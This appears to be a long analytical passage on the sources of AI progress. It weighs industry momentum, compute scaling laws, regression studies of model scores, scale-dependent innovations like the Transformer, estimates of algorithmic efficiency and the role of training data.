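AI now has many of the same supports. Chipmakers, cloud companies and power suppliers have invested in equipment that pays off only if demand continues. Staff have built careers on training large models, and customers have built products on those models. Because of these commitments, companies will probably keep improving the current kind of AI, even if another approach might have worked just as well.

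Momentum can be stopped, however. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2026), an interview with Hughes, recounts how wary town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years. In the United States, a 1978 law helped open the established power companies to competition. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's account in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* with later phases in which mature systems are reorganized, face opposition and shrink.

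A more serious problem for the argument is that momentum explains why a trend continues but not how fast it moves. Power companies and chipmakers both had strong momentum, yet their products improved at very different rates, so a supporter of the argument has to explain what sets the rate for AI.

### Forecasts that become targets

People may set the rate of progress by believing in it. In *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, MacKenzie argues that steady technical trends last partly because engineers expect them to. He accepts that such a trend has momentum, but "never momentum of its own".

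MacKenzie's main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise, for instance tenfold every five years. They used this estimate to judge how fast their next machine had to be to compete. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie that he had aimed to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert expected the chips to become about four times as fast, so the designer got the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work at once.

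The forecast also discouraged designers from aiming higher. A faster target would have brought more risk and a higher price, and few customers would pay more than about $20 million. Designers therefore treated the expected rate as both a minimum and a maximum. MacKenzie does not think belief alone is enough to make a forecast come true, since many forecasts fail and physical limits still matter.

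Moore's law seems an obvious case of a self-fulfilling forecast, but MacKenzie found hardly any research on what caused it. Mollick (2006) later took up the question, describing how forecasts based on the law became production goals and how meeting those goals strengthened belief in the law. *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)* reports that national and later international industry roadmaps forecast the exact dimensions of future chips, and that companies aimed for the same targets as their rivals. Moore himself came to see his law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry", according to *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* in Bits&Chips.

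Mollick warns that Moore's law looked steadier than it was because people kept revising it. Moore lengthened his predicted doubling time in 1975. The measure also changed, and by the early 1980s the curve mainly tracked memory chips, which had hardly mattered in 1965.

AI companies could be caught in a similar cycle. Scaling laws let a developer estimate roughly how well a larger model will perform before paying to train it. Companies also commit to computing power well in advance, as OpenAI did for 2026. If a company expects its rivals to use five times as much training compute next year, it has a reason to order chips now, and its order helps make the forecast come true.

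The evidence for this is circumstantial. Large contracts show that companies plan ahead, but they might do so because customers are already waiting. A developer who chose a model's size by extending a published trend would be a closer match to the supercomputer case.

Such forecasts also could not explain everything. Companies can make a forecast of spending come true by spending the money, but they cannot control the relationship between compute and performance in this way, because it depends on how models learn. If larger training runs brought less improvement than expected, a company could try to make up the difference with better data or more inference compute, much as the designer of the ETA 10 added processors, but this might not work. When researchers replace old benchmarks, the change in measures could also hide a slowdown, as with Moore's law.

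### A product that can do research

Another objection to the comparison is that AI, unlike turbines or solar panels, can help develop its successors. AI models can write code, test it and suggest changes to how later models are trained. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their essay leads people to underestimate how different AI may be from earlier technologies.

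A technology can, it seems, contribute to its own improvement without that improvement speeding up, and chips are a partial precedent. Mollick counts computer-aided design among the causes of denser chips, so better computers helped engineers design better computers, yet the doubling time lengthened during the 1970s. However, design software of that period mostly helped engineers carry out their ideas, whereas AI agents can also propose and test ideas.

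By March 2026, AI agents had shared credit for four records in the speedrun. *Aster* (2026), a paper on one of the agents, gives the gains from three of them as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. METR judged that none of the four ideas was deep, but that they were similar to recent human entries. One agent discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which none of the human contestants had noticed.

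Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers. They completed about 10,000 runs and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. They succeeded mainly by tuning and combining known methods, and struggled to find new ones. Prime Intellect's later *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 AI models, and the best result closed 82% of the gap to the human record.

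On Hanson's account, most progress comes from work like tuning and combining known methods. He attributes past increases in the rate of innovation to improvements in how people try new things and spread the better versions, which he calls "meta-innovation". If AI agents turn out to be an improvement of this kind, AI could still advance through thousands of small changes, but the number of changes would depend on how many agents a company could run as well as how many engineers it employed.

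## The view that growth in computing power accounts for most of the gains

The idea that computing power drives progress in AI is older than today's language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation had beaten programs built on researchers' own knowledge by a wide margin. In chess, the program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through vast numbers of positions, while most researchers had been trying to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation overtook programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

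Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. With a fixed amount, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, so it helps at first. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the programs that can use it improve the most.

Methods still matter in this account, since search and learning are themselves methods. Sutton credits the falling price of computation, but the training compute of frontier models now grows mostly because companies spend more. A 2026 essay on Econlib compares this spending to the Manhattan Project and argues that progress would be slower without it. The current version of the view therefore depends much more on industry growth than Sutton's did.

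### The cost of a fixed improvement

Scaling laws quantify this idea. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls steadily as model size, data and training compute increase together. The model's shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

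The usual formula for the effect of compute is

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly loss falls. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no one can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues used a version without a floor and found that α was about 0.05. With that value, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

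Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that developers had been dividing their compute badly between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a wide range of tests than the older Gopher, which used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other researchers have since also found that the two should grow roughly equally, although the best ratio depends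 on the quality of the data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rearrange Hoffmann's result to give the compute needed for any chosen loss:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (loss − 1.69)^6.5

The table below uses this formula to calculate what it costs to lower the loss by 0.1 at a time.

| Target loss | Training compute needed (FLOP) | Increase over the previous row |
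|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | – |
| 2.1 | 1.8 × 10²² | 4-fold |
| 2.0 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 13-fold |
| 1.8 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 67-fold |

The last row is the least certain because it is close to the floor. Gundlach and colleagues note that a later analysis of Hoffmann's data put the floor at 1.8 instead of 1.69, in which case no amount of compute would be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating scaling laws as local descriptions of the data, since the slope can differ between settings.

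If these curves are even roughly right, compute is an expensive way to improve a model, and it can account for most of the gains only because companies have bought so much of it. Loss is a poor guide to usefulness, because a small drop might make little difference to users or might mean that a model can suddenly solve problems it used to fail. Test scores measure more directly how much ability the extra compute has brought.

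### Compute and test scores in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability, with the compute used to train them. Their regression equation, with the estimated effect of compute filled in, is

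ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which the researchers use because a percentage cannot rise above 100. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to about 69%, or 80% to about 90%.

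The period effect represents improvements in methods that the whole field shares. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, any lasting advantage one company has over others with the same compute. The remainder covers everything particular to a single model. Each can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. The period effect between the first and last parts of the sample was 0.69, so shared methods were worth a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute.

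Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. According to the regression, compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the developers' own advantages 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict. Compute alone could therefore account for the whole improvement. The researchers also calculated the share of each model's score that comes from compute, which rose from 77% to 88%.

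Compute matters much less for the differences among all 809 models, explaining only 32% of the variation. Even after the researchers adjusted for compute, developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Methods also made a large difference at the lower end, where the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% needed one-fiftieth as much compute by the end of the period as at the start. These results are consistent with each other if the best models improved mainly because they were bigger, while better methods reduced the compute needed to reach older levels of ability.

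### How much depends on the choice of models

The 5,000-fold increase took about 19 months, from July 2023 to February 2025, which is a rate of more than 200-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows only fivefold a year. Much of the difference comes from the models at the start and end of that period.

Llama 2 70B was the best model of its period in the researchers' data, but it was not at the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and Epoch AI lists it among models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 12 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Starting from Llama 2 70B instead of GPT-4 makes the growth in compute look larger.

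The figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful too. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. That is four times Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model up to September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a typical rate for large training runs, the total would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

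An overestimate would also help explain the odd remainder of −1.3. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall by 0.79 and the remainder would rise by the same amount. GPT-4.5 might then look much less inefficient than it does in the regression. It may still have been weak for its size, since many people found it disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, on the news site Transformer.

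The next table shows how the result changes with different assumptions about compute. Mertens and colleagues report the first and third rows, and the other two apply their estimate of 0.79 per tenfold increase. Shared methods contribute about +0.7 in every row.

| Comparison | Growth in training compute | Contribution of compute to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, original estimate | 5,000-fold | +2.9 |
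| The same models, using Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5's chips | 160- to 720-fold | +1.7 to +2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, leaving out the LifeArchitect.ai estimates | 80-fold | +1.5 |
| Epoch AI's fivefold yearly trend, over 19 months | 13-fold | +0.9 |

The third row is the researchers' check on their result. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published training details, scored 73.2%. The paper's appendix gives the total rise as 2.5, but the two scores imply about 1.8. Compute would then account for roughly four-fifths of the rise.

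Compute contributes more than shared methods in every row, though only slightly more in the last. Methods still improved 7.5-fold in about a year and a half, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is a little faster than the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues assume. Compute dominates the original comparison because it grew so much between those two models.

The effect of compute also seems to be smaller among large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. By their formula, shared methods were equivalent to using about 51 times as much compute, rather than 7.5 times. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few models, but these are the models most like those at the frontier.

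Other parts of the study's design affect the result less. On MATH Level 5, a mathematics test, compute's share of the best model's score fell from 75% to 73% instead of rising, but it was still the largest share. Companies that increase their budgets may improve their methods at the same time, and the regression could attribute some of that improvement to compute because it adjusts for each developer's average advantage but not for changes in that advantage over time.

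The data also stop in March 2025, before most reasoning models appeared, and Mertens and colleagues excluded the ten they had because they could not measure inference compute. When those models were included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Leaving out reasoning models matters more for the period that followed. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In the regression, tripling the compute would raise a score of 70% only to about 77%, so much of the improvement in those models must have come from other sources, including methods that did not require more pretraining, the long first stage of training on text.

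On this evidence, training compute was probably the largest single source of better scores up to early 2025, but by a much smaller margin than the comparison of 5,000 with 7.5 suggests.

### Methods that gain value with scale

Mertens and colleagues assume that better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whatever the model's size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They started with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which changes were responsible.

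Their answer centers on two kinds of network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the Transformer. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. Most strong language models used LSTMs until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which can use every earlier token directly. Kaplan and colleagues had already compared the two and found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, as one might expect if a running summary loses detail.

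Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. In a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 87%, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range. A modern optimizer gave a 67% gain, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 44%. Different schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

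All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient, though multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. The researchers suggest that the combined gain was smaller because components work best with others from the same period. Including published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, raised the total to only about 76, far below 22,000.

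They then trained both kinds of network at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and found that the gap between them widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. In the scaling formula, α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. When the Transformer gets ten times as much compute, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much to keep up, so the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. The Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation because its advantage grows with compute.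 A Transformer with older components had nearly the same slope as a modern one, so the many small changes since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

The benefit of Hoffmann's advice about dividing compute between model size and data also depends on scale. The older advice worked about as well for modest compute budgets, but it became less efficient by comparison as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues extended all these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

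| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct. The original 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total they reconstructed, perhaps because of better data or many small changes they left out. The researchers also assume that developers followed the older advice about dividing compute and then switched, although it is unclear what many developers did.

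### Why efficiency can depend on spending

A company that switched to Transformers and invented nothing more would still seem to become more efficient as its models grew. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, a kind of Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. When a series of these models is trained with growing amounts of compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% each year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

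Much of the apparent progress in algorithms would therefore stop if companies stopped increasing their spending on compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of the paper. With training compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers.

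If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute. But if half of the doublings in efficiency appear only because the models are larger, as in Forethought's comparison, compute accounts for about 78%.

Those doublings depended on the Transformer as well as on compute. The fitted curves give a rough estimate of what compute could have done without it. Ten thousand times as much compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by 46% for an LSTM and 58% for a Transformer. More compute would therefore have brought a large improvement with either architecture, although LSTMs have to read text in order and would have made poor use of chips that do many calculations at once.

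More recent innovations may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models as giving a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought points to later studies that estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold and find that they grow with compute. Forethought also expects the training of reasoning models to work better at larger scale. This training rewards a model for correct answers, so a model too weak to find any has little to learn from. However, no one has cleanly measured that effect. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the benefit of extra compute rose between 2022 and 2025, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

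Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from an experiment on a model of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. He compares this with gains of 10 to 50 times or more from innovations that need a lot of compute, but those figures come from other published work. He also defines compute-dependent methods more strictly than Gundlach does, as ones that bring little or no benefit to small models. The Transformer was already well ahead at small sizes in Gundlach's experiments, so it fits Gundlach's definition better than Josephson's.

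### How far small experiments can be trusted

The main weakness of Gundlach's result is that it extrapolates far beyond its data. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took an estimated 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, based on its size and training data. The 88% figure applies to models trained with about 65,000 times as much compute. The effect of a small error in the slope of either curve grows with each tenfold increase in compute.

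Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction. When they kept the curves fixed to a measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In a harsher test, where the curves could also shift within the measured range, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper, from 6,930-fold in the abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML to 3,360-fold now.

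The share of the gain that came from scale-dependent innovations is more stable than the size of the gain. It was close to 90% in each version and remained a majority throughout the tests. That supports the broad conclusion that a few changes produced most of the gain, but some errors could affect all the estimates alike. Few researchers have studied how to train LSTMs at large scale, so with better settings they might fall behind Transformers more slowly. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan's results suggest that Transformers gain more from longer passages, so the true gap may be wider. Experiments on LSTMs several hundred times as large would help resolve this, but they would be expensive, and companies have little reason to run them on a design they abandoned years ago.

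### Why this differs from accumulated engineering

Both the computing-power view and the accumulated-engineering view attribute much of AI's progress to industry growth, but they disagree about how that growth produces it. If Gundlach's results hold, two changes supplied most of the efficiency gain in pretraining and the many smaller ones made little difference, so the claim that progress comes from many small improvements is largely wrong for pretraining. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the earlier version of Gundlach's paper, suggests that apparent algorithmic progress may come from growth in compute "rather than many incremental innovations".

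The long list of small improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun does little to contradict this view. The contestants all start with a Transformer, the most important scale-dependent innovation, so most of the improvements left for them to find are small.

The sufficiency claim is more plausible, because companies that already had the Transformer and knew how to divide their compute could make large gains by buying more chips.

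These studies also leave out the role of small engineering gains. Gundlach and colleagues count only the operations needed to reach a given loss, so their measure excludes software that carries out the same operations faster, changes that stop a large training run from failing partway through, and ways of splitting one model across thousands of chips. Without this work, companies could not have used much of the computing power they bought. Part of the yearly growth in training compute therefore comes from accumulated engineering.

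## The view that new methods and better data set the pace

Training compute cannot explain why one model outperforms another that used the same amount. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet Epoch AI notes that the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From comparisons like this one, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

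A newer example came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so these far more capable models used less than ten times as much. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which would be a 125-fold increase over three years. McCandlish's figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A reply there notes that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Our World in Data presents, is well above 10²⁶ FLOP.

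Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that better algorithms have been the main source of the growth in AI capabilities over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kaplan co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, so he is unlikely to underrate compute.

### Measuring what compute does not explain

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate it much as economists estimate productivity. If a country's output grows by 3% in a year, and growth in its workforce and machinery would account for 2%, economists attribute the remaining 1% to productivity. This residual includes better technology, but also anything the economists failed to count, such as workers becoming better educated.

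For AI, the calculation is

efficiency gain = (rise in score / points gained per tenfold increase in compute) − growth in compute

The efficiency gain and the growth in compute are both measured in tenfold steps. Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points in a year, and a tenfold increase in training compute raises the index by 10 points. The year's rise then equals 1.4 steps. If compute grew fivefold that year, it accounts for about 0.7 steps. Efficiency accounts for the remaining 0.7, a factor of about 5.

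The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of this table describes the same 14-point rise.

| Assumed value of ten times the compute | Assumed growth in compute | Implied gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| 10 points | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| 7 points | 5-fold | 20-fold |
| 10 points | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |

Companies often keep their training compute secret, and any error in an outsider's estimate becomes part of the residual. Small samples make this problem worse. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If we treat that as a month of progress, efficiency was growing about 240 million-fold a year. Epoch AI dismisses such results as outliers, since the comparison probably reflects differences between the two companies more than progress made that month.

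Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make gains in efficiency look larger than they are. Researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model and leave out the larger model's. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model from Google, and took only 3% as much compute to train, but that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. Developers can also tailor a model to the tests, which raises its score by more than its usefulness.

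Even the choice of target can change the estimate. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program that won an image recognition contest in 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI later studied about a hundred image recognition models and estimated a halving time of 9 months, with a range from 4 to 25. It attributed roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to larger datasets.

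That study also found that estimates like Hernandez and Brown's can vary about tenfold depending on the level of performance chosen. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to add little. If the target is hard, the old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, and nearly all the progress then appears to come from newer methods.

### The estimates for language models

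Ho and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate for language models, a threefold gain each year, using data from 2012 to 2023. In 2025, Ho and colleagues published a second study with higher estimates, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published one of their own.

Most of these studies fit an equation for how capability depends on compute and time to many models at once. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, instead measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell. Scher did this for many levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold.

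| Estimate | Training covered | Method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | Mainly an equation | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | Equation | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result | Mostly pretraining | Equation | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), simpler regression | Mostly pretraining | Equation | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
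| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | Mostly pretraining | Falling requirement | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Includes some post-training | Falling requirement | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, for the following year |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training | Judgment based on the studies above | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The studies agree only that efficiency has been rising quickly, probably by several times a year. They are not fully independent, since Scher relied on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. All of them miss some of the gains from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, because companies publish so little about the compute it takes. A separate study found that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on difficult science and mathematics tests, but that gain came from a single change and is not a yearly rate.

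Parker Whitfill has criticized the statistics behind one of the equations. The equation made algorithmic efficiency depend only on the date, which assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Some companies clearly have better methods than others. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report.

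If the companies with the best methods also have the largest training runs, the equation will attribute some of the gains from methods to compute, and the residual will be too small. If companies with weaker methods use more compute to keep up, the residual will be too large. Whitfill argued that growth might be as much as nine times slower than the equation's estimate, and the Epoch AI researcher who helped design the equation calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Still, Whitfill's own estimate, made with Snodin and Becker, is a threefold gain each year, so the disagreement is mostly about how precisely anyone can know the rate.

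### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's title refers to catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods bring to the most capable models. Suppose a company reaches a new level of capability with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed falls 60-fold in a year, a rival can reach the same level the next year with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the first company uses another 10²⁶ FLOP, it might improve much less than it would have with the old methods and 60 times as much compute.

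Companies behind the frontier have an advantage because a better model already exists. They can train on its outputs or use it to write practice problems, and they know that the capability is achievable. A company at the frontier has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI similarly argues that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce but does not by itself give a company access to more advanced ones.

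The question here is whether industry growth explains how fast the frontier advances. The 16- to 60-fold range is the wrong figure to compare with spending, because it measures how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls. If frontier efficiency rose 60-fold a year and compute fivefold, effective compute would grow 300-fold. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate also refers to the cost of reaching a fixed capability, so it may be too high for the frontier as well. Catch-up rates matter more for estimating how soon companies with small budgets can build models as good as today's best.

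### GPT-4o and o3

Direct evidence about the frontier comes from two companies' internal measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of their training.

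In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures. He pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The table below gives each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies' losses are on different scales.

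| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, yet o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI made GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pretraining. It predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. The result does not depend on Anthropic's version of the index, since Epoch AI gives o3 147 on the original.

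This is strong evidence that larger pretraining runs did not produce the improvement. It is weaker evidence against computing power in general, because reinforcement learning also takes compute, and o3 uses more compute than GPT-4o when it works through a problem. Without figures for both uses of compute, no one can tell how many of the 22 points came from the new method and how many from the compute OpenAI put into it. A supporter of the computing-power view could fairly say that OpenAI had found a better way to use its chips.

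The measurements have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text and that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. The difference in tokens could distort comparisons with GPT-4, but probably not the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. He reads the data as showing little change in pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

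Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the same thing happens more widely. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's ECI score from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models, because developers of downloadable models can learn from those models, which may make the developers' own post-training gains unusually large.

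Pretraining has also become more important again. Cotra and Denain find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. These improvements could come from larger training runs, better methods or better data, and the loss figures alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

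### The argument that data did most of the work

Some supporters of this view think better data matters much more than new methods. If training efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI doubts that design changes could explain so large a gain, because the two models' designs are still fairly similar.

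Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI summarizes, attributes most of the gain to data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered text from the web. They now filter and rewrite that text, and generate new text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and Surge AI, a training data supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue.

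Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* extends this argument to the history of the field. It links each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that developers had not used on a large scale before.

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks, from 2012 | ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images |
| Transformers, from 2017 | Text from across the web |
| Training on human preferences, from 2022 | People's judgments of which answers are better |
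| Reasoning models, from 2024 | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers |

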